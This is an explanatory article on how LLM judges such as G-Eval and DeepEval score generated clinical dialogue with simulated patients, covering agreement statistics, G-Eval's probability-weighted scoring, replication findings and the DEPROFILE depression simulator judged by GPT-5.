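# Scoring Generated Clinical Dialogue with G-Eval and Other LLM Judges: Reliability and Known Biases

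## Simulated patients, model judges and measures of agreement

Generated clinical dialogue is conversation between a patient and a clinician in which a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by predicting likely continuations, writes one or both parts. Researchers can produce far more of it than clinicians have time to read, so they often have a second LLM grade it from 1 to 5 on written criteria. The method they name most often is G-Eval, published in 2023, in which the model drafts its own evaluation steps before it scores. How well these scores can substitute for a clinician's depends partly on the models and partly on what counts as agreement between two raters.

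### Simulated patients and their uses

A simulated patient is a language model instructed to answer as a patient. Medical schools have long used the term for trained human actors, also called standardised patients, and this older sense still appears in the literature. The model's instructions contain a profile of written facts it must follow, such as age, personality, symptoms and life events. The language model that plays the patient is called the backbone. The simulated patient talks with a human trainee or with another model playing a doctor or therapist.

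The patient prompt in *CP-Env* (2025), a simulated hospital for testing medical language models, is typical. It assigns the backbone model the role of a simulated patient, supplies a case, and instructs the model to answer from that case and volunteer nothing the doctor has not asked about. The case includes the medical history and physical examination findings but omits laboratory results and the diagnosis, since a real patient would not arrive knowing them.

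Other profiles are more elaborate. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) tests a chatbot that helps people choose an antidepressant. Its simulated patients combine a medical profile from health records with a linguistic profile (how much medical vocabulary the patient has) and a behavioural profile (how the patient engages with questions). Each medical fact has an index number, so if a patient says "talked to someone", the researchers can trace the phrase back to a record entry for individual psychotherapy. Sabour, Ng and Huang (2026), in *PatientHub*, collect 16 published simulators in one software package. In some of them, the patient also has an internal state that changes during the conversation.

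Training clinicians is the oldest use of simulated patients. Human actors give realistic practice, but *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) describes them as costly and slow to recruit, train and keep. The training is meant to relieve a large shortage of clinicians. Sabour and colleagues cite a global median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. Practising with a language model is cheaper, but it does not necessarily teach anything. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with simulated patients, with or without automatic feedback on their replies. The group that received feedback got better at reflecting back what the patient had said and at asking questions. The group that only practised did not improve at either, and its empathy fell by about half a standard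 deviation. One explanation the researchers offer is that the simulated patients reacted the same way to empathetic and unempathetic remarks, so the trainees gradually stopped trying to be empathetic.

Simulated patients also let developers test chatbots. If a therapy bot gives dangerous advice to a simulated patient, nobody is harmed, and developers can test fifty versions of the bot on the same patient.

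The remaining use of simulated patients is to replace transcripts that cannot be shared. Privacy law protects the health information in recorded consultations, which makes the recordings hard to obtain and laborious to anonymise. Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, had four models write both sides of consultations about ten plastic surgery procedures, taking an average of 23.6 seconds per transcript. All 40 invented patients were women between 25 and 65, and ten were named Maria.

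### From word overlap to model judges

Older automatic measures of text quality, such as BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation, count the short word sequences that a text shares with a reference written by a person. This works tolerably when there is something close to a right answer, but a patient's reply has none. "I haven't slept since my sister died" and "Nights are bad, ever since the funeral" could come from the same profile, yet the only word they share is "since". A clinician would act in opposite ways on "I have thoughts of suicide" and "I have no thoughts of suicide", although the sentences are almost identical.

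*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of model judges in medicine, describes an experiment by Brake and Schaaf on two systems that write clinical notes. ROUGE scores did not distinguish the systems, but five human reviewers who read 40 notes found that one system contradicted itself about the patient's age, gender or body parts much more often than the other.

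Human reading is therefore the standard, but it is too slow for a team that changes its simulator every week to repeat after each change. In one evaluation of record summaries that Genovese and colleagues report, physicians took around ten minutes per summary and a model took 22 seconds. In another, clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from hospital narratives as supported or unsupported by the record, or just over seven minutes per statement.

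An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, usually written by another model. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual name for this practice and published the first systematic study of it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. On general chatbot questions, they found that GPT-4 and human voters preferred the same answer more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. Medical researchers adopted LLM judges late, but their use then grew very quickly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 7 healthcare studies with LLM judges from 2024, 81 from 2025, and another 46 from the first two months of 2026.

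Besides the text, the judge receives a rubric, which contains the written criteria and the scale. A human rater can use the same rubric. Sabour and colleagues distinguish rubrics by the kind of answer they call for, which can be a yes or no (did the patient mention self-harm?), a mark from 1 to 5, a label such as "good" or "bad", or the passages that contradict the profile. The 1-to-5 form leaves the most to interpretation, because someone has to decide what counts as a 3. Haider and colleagues wrote indicators for each mark on each of their seven criteria. Even so, before the main scoring began, their three clinicians scored three pilot transcripts independently and then met to agree on how to read the criteria.

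In pointwise scoring, the judge grades one text at a time on a scale. In pairwise comparison, it reads two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues describe drawbacks of both methods. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so comparing ten systems takes 45 pairs. Pairwise verdicts can also depend on which text comes first. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Pointwise scoring avoids both problems, but it may miss small differences between two good texts, and its scores tend to drift when the judge model changes. The 1-to-5 scores common in work on simulated patients are pointwise and have the same weaknesses.

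Neither format is much use for detecting a fault that appears only across a whole set of patients. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares the questionnaire answers of 17 models, each playing psychiatric patients, with those of real people who had the same total score. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real people, depending on the questionnaire and the model. On the PHQ-9, which asks about nine symptoms of depression, real respondents with high totals answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the items, while the models did so for at most 4.5%. The models produced nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas real people have some symptoms badly and others not at all. Each transcript can be plausible on its own, so a judge that grades transcripts one at a time cannot mark them down for being too alike.

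### Correlation and agreement

Researchers test an LLM judge by having people score some of the same texts and comparing the two sets of scores. They can use any of several statistics for the comparison, which measure different things.

Three of the measures of agreement are correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and don't depend on the overall level of the scores. Pearson's r measures how closely a plot of one rater's scores against the other's follows a straight line. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so it reflects the order of the texts but not the spacing between their scores. Kendall's τ is the share of text pairs that the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. If a judge gives every text a 5, all three are undefined because the judge's scores don't vary.

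Cohen's kappa (κ) is for categories. It takes the share of texts on which two raters chose the same category, p, and allows for the share they would match by luck given how often each uses each category, c:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance can be large. Li and colleagues cite a study in which the judge and experts matched on 80% of items but κ was only 0.59, which implies that chance alone would have produced matches on about half. Unweighted κ also counts a 4 against a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. This is harsh on a five-point scale, so weighted versions take the size of the disagreement into account.

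The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the statistic clinical researchers tend to use for numerical ratings. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain it by splitting every score into parts: an overall average, the true level of the thing rated, a bias that belongs to the rater, and noise. Each part except the average has a variance, and the ICC is a ratio of variances. In its absolute-agreement form,

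ICC = text variance / (text variance + rater variance + noise variance)

and in its consistency form the rater variance drops out of the denominator. Put differently, as Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, do, consistency asks whether one rater's score equals the other's plus a constant, and absolute agreement asks whether the two scores are equal. For single raters the usual labels are ICC(2,1) for absolute agreement and ICC(3,1) for consistency. A "k" in place of the 1 means that the figure describes the average of several raters, which is nearly always higher.

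Measures of agreement can differ widely on the same scores. In an invented example, experts give three dialogues 2, 2.5 and 3, and a judge gives them 4, 4.5 and 5. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, although the judge scores every dialogue 2 points higher.

| Dialogue | Experts | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 3 | 5 |

The judge ranks the dialogues in the same order as the experts, with the same spacing between scores, so the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations all equal 1. The dialogues differ in steps of half a point, which gives a variance of 0.25. The raters' averages are 2.5 and 4.5, which gives a variance of 2. The raters differ by exactly two points on every dialogue, so the residual variance is zero. The consistency ICC is therefore 0.25 / 0.25 = 1, while the absolute-agreement ICC(2,1) is 0.25 / (0.25 + 2 + 0) = 0.11.

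Which figure matters depends on what somebody wants to do with the scores. To pick the best of the three dialogues, the judge is as good as the experts. But a team that keeps only dialogues with a mark of at least 4 would keep all of them on the judge's scores and none on the experts'. And the statement "our simulated patient scores 4.5 out of 5" is a claim about level, for which a correlation offers no support at all. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both forms of the ICC whenever they differ, since the difference is itself the sign of a systematic bias. (A constant bias is also the easiest kind to correct, given some expert scores from which to estimate it.)

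As a rule of thumb, Koo and Li rate an ICC below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and anything higher as excellent. They recommend applying these bands to the whole confidence interval, not only the estimate, and suggest at least 30 varied items and three raters. More variety can raise the ICC even when the judge's error stays the same. If the experts had given 1, 2 and 3 and the judge 3, 4 and 5, the judge's scores would still be exactly two points too high, but the ICC(2,1) would rise to 0.33 because the dialogues differ more from one another. A low ICC can therefore come from a bad judge or from a batch of very similar dialogues.

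### What disagreement among human raters does to the comparison

These comparisons use experts' scores as the standard, but experts disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them. Suppose that half the variance in each expert's scores is noise, independent of the other experts' noise. Two experts' scores will then correlate at 0.50. A perfect judge, which gave every dialogue its true score, would correlate at only 0.71 with a single expert, because no judge can predict noise. It would correlate at 0.87 with the average of three experts, because averaging cancels some of the noise. Readers therefore need to know how closely clinicians agree with each other to judge whether a correlation of 0.7 with one clinician is mediocre or the best possible.

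Comparing a judge with the average of several experts can also make the judge look better than the experts when it isn't. A judge exactly as noisy as one expert scores 0.61 against the three-expert average, which looks better than the 0.50 between pairs of experts. The judge scores higher only because the average is less noisy than a single expert's ratings. An expert compared with the average of the other two scores 0.58.

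He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, turn this fairer comparison into a procedure and apply it to ratings of software texts. They call treating a pooled human score as uniquely correct the "ground-truth illusion". In one of their data sets, six people rated 400 notes that programmers had written about code changes, and for nearly half of the notes the ratings differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. Across three data sets, the best judges from the original studies scored below a human rater on the same test. The sizes of these effects need not carry over to psychiatry, but the statistical argument does. It applies, for instance, to the hospital narratives that took 1,618 hours to label. Genovese and colleagues report that clinicians there agreed with one another on between 66.6% and 88.5% of statements, depending on the type, while an automatic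 checker matched the clinicians' settled label on up to 92.7%. That is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the checker is better than a clinician, because each clinician was compared with other individuals and the checker with the settled label.

Agreement among humans also helps show whether a judge disagrees with them because of its own errors or because the criterion is hard to apply. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users contradict them, the judge and a human coder reached a κ of 0.52 on one distinction. Two human coders reached only 0.54, so most of the difficulty lay in the distinction itself. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators agreed almost perfectly (an ICC(2,k) of 0.996), so any large gap between them and the judge is hard to attribute to the humans. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*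 (2026) reports judge–human agreement as a share of the agreement among humans on the same answers to questions about culture. The share was 88% for task quality, but 58% and 66% for two more subjective criteria. Raters of simulated patients mostly use subjective criteria, so human agreement, which serves as the limit for the judge, should be lower there, and the judge should fall further short of it.

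A judge that agrees with one consistent panel of human raters may not agree with another, because each panel can consistently reward different things. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, studied 1,600 summaries rated by both experts and crowdworkers. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so noise does not explain the difference, and the two groups were evidently rewarding different things. Agreement can also change with how researchers combine the ratings of a single panel. Li and colleagues mention a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of the experts on 51%. The choice of panel matters for simulated patients because a psychiatrist and a person who has lived with depression can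 each claim to know what a convincing patient sounds like.

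## How G-Eval turns written criteria into a score

Liu, Iter and colleagues at Microsoft designed the method in *G-EVAL* (2023) to score news summaries and chatbot replies, not clinical dialogue. It requires neither a reference text for comparison nor a specially trained model. A person writes the task and the criterion, and the judge model writes its own evaluation steps. The model then fills in a short form with a number, and a formula uses the model's uncertainty about that number to calculate a score with decimals.

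### The prompt

The prompt opens with a task introduction. For summaries, the task is to rate one summary of a news article on one metric. The introduction also includes the instruction to "keep this document open while reviewing", which makes sense only for a person at a screen, so the wording probably came from instructions for human raters.

The prompt then gives the criterion's name, scale and definition. Coherence is scored from 1 to 5, and its definition says that a summary should develop its topic from one sentence to the next, but doesn't explain what separates a 3 from a 4. The criterion for how engaging a chatbot's reply is uses a scale of only 1 to 3 but describes every score. For example, a 1 is generic and dull, while a 3 is very interesting or offers an interesting fact.

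Each prompt covers a single criterion, so a text scored on four criteria goes through the judge four times. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses one criterion at a time in its main runs, to avoid halo effects, in which a rater's impression of one quality affects the marks for others. For example, a judge scoring several criteria together could give a simulated patient higher marks for having the right symptoms because the patient tells a vivid story.

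To get the evaluation steps, the researchers add the line "Evaluation Steps:" after the criterion and let the model continue. For coherence, it produced three steps: read the article and find its main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. The model writes the steps from the task and the criterion, before it is given any text to grade, and the same steps then go into the prompt for every text. Liu and colleagues call this an automatic chain of thought, which is a little misleading because the steps are closer to a marking guide, while a chain of thought is usually a model's written reasoning about a particular case.

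The text to be graded follows. The prompt ends with the heading "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)", the name of the criterion and a colon, so the model will most likely write a digit next.

G-Eval needs little change to score dialogues with simulated patients. Suppose the criterion is event richness, meaning how concrete, varied and clearly dated the life events in a dialogue are. Researchers have since applied this criterion to simulated patients with depression. The prompt's introduction would describe a transcript instead of a summary. The model might write steps such as listing the patient's life events, checking each one for a time, a place and other people, and assigning a score from 1 to 5. The form would end with "Event richness:".

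### From probabilities to decimals

Liu and colleagues saw two problems with using the model's digit alone as the score. On some tasks, the models gave most texts the same digit, such as 3. They also nearly always answered in whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts of different quality got the same score.

A language model has more to offer at that point than one digit. It writes text in small units called tokens, and before it writes each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. G-Eval uses the probabilities of all the marks on the scale:

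score = Σ p(s) × s

Here s is a mark, p(s) is the model's probability of writing that mark, and the sum covers every mark on the scale. Some probability usually goes to tokens that aren't marks, such as a space or the word "three". Programs that apply the formula therefore tend to divide each mark's probability by the total for all the marks, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example, a judge reads two dialogues for event richness and gives marks 1 and 2 no probability for either.

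| Dialogue | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely mark | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 4 | 3.85 |

For dialogue A the sum is 0.10 × 3 + 0.55 × 4 + 0.35 × 5 = 4.25. Without weighting, both dialogues would score 4. The weighted score separates them because the judge gave 5 a higher probability than 3 for A, and the reverse for B. The decimals reflect how the judge spread its probability across the scores, not a finer count of events. A 4.0 can come from a judge that puts all its probability on 4 or from one that splits it evenly between 3 and 5.

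GPT-4 did not return token probabilities in 2023, so Liu and colleagues estimated them. They had the model answer each prompt 20 times, with its temperature (the setting for randomness) at 1 and no cut-off for unlikely tokens. Under those settings the model draws each answer in proportion to its probabilities, so the share of the 20 answers that are a 5 estimates p(5). The formula then gives the average of the 20 marks. If dialogue A received two 3s, eleven 4s and seven 5s, its score would be 4.25.

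With twenty draws, the standard error for dialogue A is about 0.14. A and B would come out in the wrong order only about 2% of the time, but two dialogues with a similar spread of marks that differed by 0.1 would do so more than a quarter of the time.

Repeated answers seem to be a fair substitute for the probabilities. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o-mini grade 96,800 journal articles from 1 to 4, five times each. The token probabilities from one run closely, though not exactly, matched how often each mark appeared in the other runs. They also asked the model to write out a percentage for each mark, but more than half of the answers were the same list of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, regardless of the article. Scores computed from such lists tracked research quality much less well than scores the model gave when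 asked for one in the ordinary way.

### Tests against human ratings

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on three existing sets of human ratings, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. Both models are long out of date, so the results are mainly useful for showing which parts of the method mattered.

The largest test used SummEval, which has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. People had rated every summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Liu and colleagues correlated G-Eval's scores with these ratings and reported a mean Spearman correlation of 0.514 with GPT-4 as the judge and 0.401 with GPT-3.5. The best earlier method, a smaller model trained for evaluation called UniEval, reached 0.474, and the ROUGE word-overlap measures reached 0.165 to 0.205.

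They then took parts of the method away. The table gives the results with GPT-4. Its third column is a fresh average of the four criteria, because the published means for these rows don't match the criterion scores printed beside them. (For the older methods they do match.)

| Version | Mean Spearman, as published | Average of the four criteria | Mean Kendall, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full G-Eval | 0.514 | 0.536 | 0.418 |
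| Without the generated steps | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.407 |
| Without probabilities | 0.502 | 0.519 | 0.446 |
| Simplest prompt, asking only for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.479 | 0.465 | 0.377 |

On either set of averages, the generated steps and the weighting each added less than 0.02 to GPT-4's Spearman correlation. GPT-4 with the simplest prompt already performed about as well as UniEval. G-Eval's strong results in 2023 therefore came mostly from GPT-4. The weighting made a bigger difference with the weaker GPT-3.5, raising the mean Spearman correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

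The Kendall column looks odd, since removing the probabilities raised τ from 0.418 to 0.446. Liu and colleagues put this down to ties. Whole-number marks leave many summaries level, and τ counts a tied pair as neither right nor wrong. Suppose that human raters have put 100 pairs of dialogues in a clear order, and that a judge with whole-number marks agrees on 50 pairs, disagrees on 10 and ties on 40. The usual tie-adjusted τ divides agreements minus disagreements by the square root of the untied pairs times all pairs:

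τ = (50 − 10) / √(60 × 100) = 0.52

Weighted scores break the 40 ties. These tend to be the closest pairs, so say that the judge gets 22 of them right and 18 wrong:

τ = (72 − 28) / 100 = 0.44

The judge now ranks every pair and gets most of the 40 new ones right, yet τ has fallen. It would have to get about 26 of them right for τ to stay the same. Using τ to compare a judge that gives whole-number marks with one that gives weighted scores is therefore unfair to the second.

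The dialogue test used Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about interesting facts. G-Eval's scores had a mean Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.588 when GPT-4 was the judge and 0.585 when GPT-3.5 was, compared with 0.417 for UniEval. This test is the most similar to conversations with simulated patients, but the judge rated individual candidate replies rather than whole conversations.

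QAGS, the third collection, concerns summaries that state things their source article doesn't support. GPT-4 reached a mean Spearman correlation of 0.611, compared with 0.575 for UniEval and 0.461 for GPT-3.5. The QAGS prompt that Liu and colleagues published is a yes-or-no question about factual inconsistency, with no generated steps or five-point scale, so the result is weak evidence about the full method.

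These tests used news summaries and small talk, not clinical text, and the raters had no reason to ask whether a person with depression would talk that way. The results are all correlations, which don't measure absolute agreement. Liu and colleagues also warned that GPT-4 scored model-written summaries above human-written ones, which matters when every text in a study comes from a model.

### Do the steps help, and should the judge explain itself?

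In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) noted that the generated steps had brought only a small gain, and tested them again on SummEval and Topical-Chat. Their judge was ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5), and they averaged 20 answers per text, as Liu and colleagues had done with GPT-4. On SummEval, the steps raised the Pearson correlation with human ratings from 0.344 to 0.450 for coherence, with smaller gains for consistency and relevance, but lowered it from 0.361 to 0.319 for fluency. On Topical-Chat, they made no significant difference on three criteria and reduced the correlation on the fourth, whether a reply used the supplied fact. Chiang and Lee attribute these results to the steps often just paraphrasing the criterion. The steps for coherence fit that description fairly well.

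Chiang and Lee removed the generated steps from G-Eval and changed how the prompt asked for the score. Telling the model to give only a score worked less well than the alternatives.

| What ChatGPT had to write | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, with generated steps (G-Eval) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| Score only, without steps | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
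| Score, then an explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then a score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

(Pearson correlations with human ratings on SummEval.)

Asking for an explanation either before or after the score beat G-Eval's own format on every criterion. Analysis before the score might help the model choose it. The benefit of explaining afterwards is harder to account for, because a language model writes from left to right and the score is already fixed when the explanation begins. Chiang and Lee suggest, without testing it directly, that a model told to explain its score picks one that is easier to explain, and that such scores tend to be closer to human ones.

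Asking for an explanation also made the scores less sensitive to temperature and prompt wording. When Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.3, G-Eval's correlation for coherence dropped from 0.450 to 0.356, while the correlation for the version that asked for an explanation after the score dropped only from 0.557 to 0.548. When they added a line telling ChatGPT to act as a human rater, G-Eval's correlation fell to 0.308, but the versions with explanations stayed well above 0.5.

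Chiang and Lee tested only one model, and it was not GPT-4, which produced G-Eval's best results. They tried to reproduce the published GPT-4 figures from the data and code that Liu and colleagues had released, but could not. They also found that the released fluency results came from a prompt that had no generated steps and used a scale of 1 to 3, where the human raters had used 1 to 5. Still, the Kendall correlations they recalculated for GPT-4 are all within 0.024 of the published ones. These problems therefore cast more doubt on which prompt produced which number than on how well GPT-4 did, and they make a difference of 0.014 between two versions of the prompt hard to take seriously.

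### Averaging and long reasoning since 2023

Later research supports the weighted score more than the generated steps. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge's score distribution with its most likely score. Four judge models, tested with several prompt formats, had to pick which of two answers people had preferred. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9 without explaining its scores, the mean picked the right answer 88.0% of the time and the most likely score 84.0%. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 79.3% and 72.2%.

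Ties account for much of the gap. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs using the mean still gave the correct choice 72% of the time. Even on a finer scale of 1 to 99, its most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs, presumably because it kept using the same few numbers.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found the same on other material, including SummEval and Topical-Chat. They tried five scales, from 1–3 up to 1–100, on small judge models. In most runs, weighted scores correlated better with human ratings than the most likely mark did, but each of the five scales did best in some cases. Other recent work treats the weighting as standard. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) computes its scores with the same sum. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) leaves single yes-or-no verdicts out of its main comparisons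 because drawing one verdict from the distribution produces many ties and loses most of the information about ranking.

Wang and colleagues found that having the judge write a short explanation before its score narrowed the distribution of scores. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. After writing an explanation that supports a 4, the model puts nearly all its probability on 4, so the weighted score is hardly different from a plain 4. When Wang and colleagues used the mean of the distribution as an answer's score, accuracy was higher without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons.

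The apparent contradiction with Chiang and Lee may come from a difference in procedure. Wang and colleagues had the model write one explanation and read the probabilities after it. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 answers, each with its own explanation, and some of those explanations could have supported a 3 and others a 5. Averaging over them probably keeps the uncertainty that a single explanation removes. It also takes far more computation, since the model has to write 20 explanations instead of 20 digits.

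Thelwall and Yang found the trade-off on a large scale. Letting GPT-4o-mini discuss an article before grading it gave better scores than asking for the grade alone, if they used only the grade it gave. When they weighted the grade-only prompt's grades by token probability, that prompt did slightly better than the one with discussion in fields that held 98% of the articles.

Many current judges are models trained to reason at length before they answer, which goes further than prompting a model for a brief explanation. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found such models more accurate than ordinary ones and more consistent under tests for bias. Giving the ordinary models worked examples or a rubric did not close the gap. On a multilingual benchmark, the reasoning model scored 84.45 and the ordinary one 75.57. When someone chooses a judge today, this kind of training probably matters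 more than anything in G-Eval's prompt, though these results don't settle whether one answer from a reasoning model is better than an average of several.

Long reasoning also makes the formula harder to apply. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that grade answers about images, notes that a judge may write "Step 2" or "5 charts" before its verdict, so a program could read the probabilities at the wrong digit. The researchers searched for the marker "Score:" and used the first digit after it. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so they gave any score missing from that list a probability of 0.00001. Thelwall and Yang could get only five tokens from OpenAI, which can be enough for a scale of 1 to 5 but not for one of 1 to 100.

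### DeepEval's version and what "following G-Eval" can mean

Many users encounter G-Eval through DeepEval, an open-source testing package from Confident AI. DeepEval's *G-Eval* documentation reports more than 10 million runs a day. The package follows the outline of the 2023 method. The user writes a criterion in plain language, the judge model (GPT-5.4 by default) turns it into evaluation steps, and the program weights the score by token probabilities.

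The package also departs from the original in ways that affect the scores. It returns a written reason with each score, whereas G-Eval's form allowed only the score. According to Confident AI, the judge scores in whole numbers from 0 to 10 because these are more reliable, and the program then divides by 10 to give a final score from 0 to 1. Users can add a rubric that describes bands of marks on the 0-to-10 scale. A strict mode replaces the scale with 1 for a perfect text and 0 for anything else. Another version reads a whole conversation and returns a single score. This suits simulated patients, but Liu and colleagues did not test whole-conversation scoring on Topical-Chat.

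DeepEval also handles the steps differently. If the user supplies only a criterion, it writes new steps on every run, so two runs can grade the same dialogue by different instructions. The documentation gives this as the usual reason for inconsistent scores and advises users to supply fixed steps. *G-Eval Simply Explained*, a guide by Vongthongsri, one of the company's founders, recommends starting with a short criterion and switching to explicit steps once the criterion is settled. That advice is sensible, but it turns the steps that made the method distinctive in 2023 into ordinary instructions that a person has approved.

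A paper that reports scoring patients "following G-Eval" may therefore have omitted much of the method. The weighting is the easiest part to omit because it needs either token probabilities or many repeated answers. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it as optional, for use where probabilities are available. Older DeepEval documentation from Confident AI describes it as automatic except with a custom model, so a hospital that ran the package on its own private model may have got unweighted scores without noticing. If the individual dialogues all have whole-number scores on the judge's scale, that suggests the weighting is missing and the scores have the problem with ties that the formula was meant to solve.

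Other changes to G-Eval are less noticeable. Researchers may write the evaluation steps themselves or omit them, which may make little difference, judging by Chiang and Lee's evidence. They may ask for a reason with the score, which is likely to be an improvement. Putting all the criteria into one prompt saves money, but it brings back the risk of halo effects. Few teams can repeat the comparison with human ratings that gave G-Eval its reputation for every new rubric. The 0.514 correlation with human ratings is for GPT-4 scoring news summaries on four particular criteria, so a study of simulated patients that uses the same prompt format can't assume the same correlation.

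*JudgeMoE* recommends that papers report at least the scale, the rule for extracting a score from the judge's output, and whether an averaged score came from token probabilities or from the scores the judge wrote. For G-Eval, readers would also want the exact wording of the evaluation steps and the number of answers the judge gave for each text.

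## Event richness and symptom consistency scored by GPT-5 and by experts

DEPROFILE is a simulated patient with depression whose life events come from dated social-media posts. In *Synthetic or Authentic?*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score it and several other simulated patients from 1 to 5, and recruited eight psychiatric experts to score a sample of the dialogues. Among the five systems the experts saw, GPT-5 and the experts both ranked DEPROFILE first for event richness, but they ranked the other four differently. GPT-5's scores were about 1.5 points higher on average.

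### How DEPROFILE builds a patient

Many earlier simulators give the model a few symptoms and personality traits and have it generate the rest, so the patient has no real past. DEPROFILE supplies one from three collections of records. The symptoms come from 1,340 diagnostic interviews in Chinese, each labelled for 41 symptoms as present, absent or not mentioned. Personality and manner of speaking come from counselling dialogues with 300 clients. The life events come from about 37,000 depression-related posts by 6,803 Twitter users.

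The three collections cover different people, so Li and colleagues matched similar people across them. They joined an interview to a counselling dialogue only if the demographics matched and no symptoms conflicted, which gave 3,258 profiles. To each profile they attached an average of 88 Twitter users with the same demographics, a similar personality and similar symptoms. More than 80% of a Twitter user's symptoms were supposed to appear in the clinical profile, although the one example profile they print has a symptom match of 0.67.

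A DEPROFILE patient therefore combines an illness and life events that come from real people, though no one person had both. Six clinical researchers read 30 randomly chosen profiles and found no fundamental contradictions between symptoms and events, which is probably the most this kind of matching can offer.

A program then turns the posts into "memory cards". Each card summarises about a week and has a relative date such as "14 days ago". The cards go into the patient's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. The prompt also contains the patient's demographics, levels of depression and suicide risk, and personality, along with the symptoms to affirm and to deny and some real dialogue to imitate.

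Li and colleagues also ran reduced versions of DEPROFILE to find out which parts mattered. The basic patient has only demographics, risk levels and personality, and another version adds the symptom list. They also compared DEPROFILE with two published simulators, Patient-Ψ and Eeyore, by fitting those projects' profiles to their own prompt format and running them on the same four backbones. *Eeyore* (2025) describes a model trained to play clients with depression, but Li and colleagues tested its profiles without that model.

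Every patient answers a fixed list of 63 questions. Of these, 39 cover the symptoms one at a time, and ten cover life events three months ago, in the month in between and in the last week.

### What GPT-5 reads and returns

GPT-5 reads the exact system prompt given to the patient model, followed by the dialogue. Its instructions are to act as an expert in clinical psychology. It replies once, in JSON (a text format that programs can read), with whole-number scores for persona faithfulness, event richness and symptom consistency, along with brief reasons and a list of the life events it found.

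Li and colleagues say their scoring follows G-Eval, but their printed prompt shares little with the method Liu and colleagues published beyond the written criteria and the form.

| | G-Eval as published | DEPROFILE's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria per prompt | One | Three |
| Evaluation steps | Written by the model | None |
| Output | A score only | Three scores, reasons and a list of events |
| Final score | Weighted by probability | Whole number |
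| Text graded | A summary or a single reply | A whole interview |

Asking GPT-5 for reasons may well have helped, since Chiang and Lee got better scores from a judge that explained its scores. Scoring three criteria together risks halo effects, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that LLM judges often blur criteria such as fluency and relevance. GPT-5 kept these three apart to some extent. Li and colleagues ran three pairs of patients that differed only in whether they had a timeline. With the timeline, event richness rose by 0.10 to 0.29, while persona faithfulness and symptom consistency fell by 0.07 to 0.14. A halo effect would have moved all three in the same direction. The fall in symptom consistency may be real, because a matched Twitter user can add symptoms that the clinical profile lacks.

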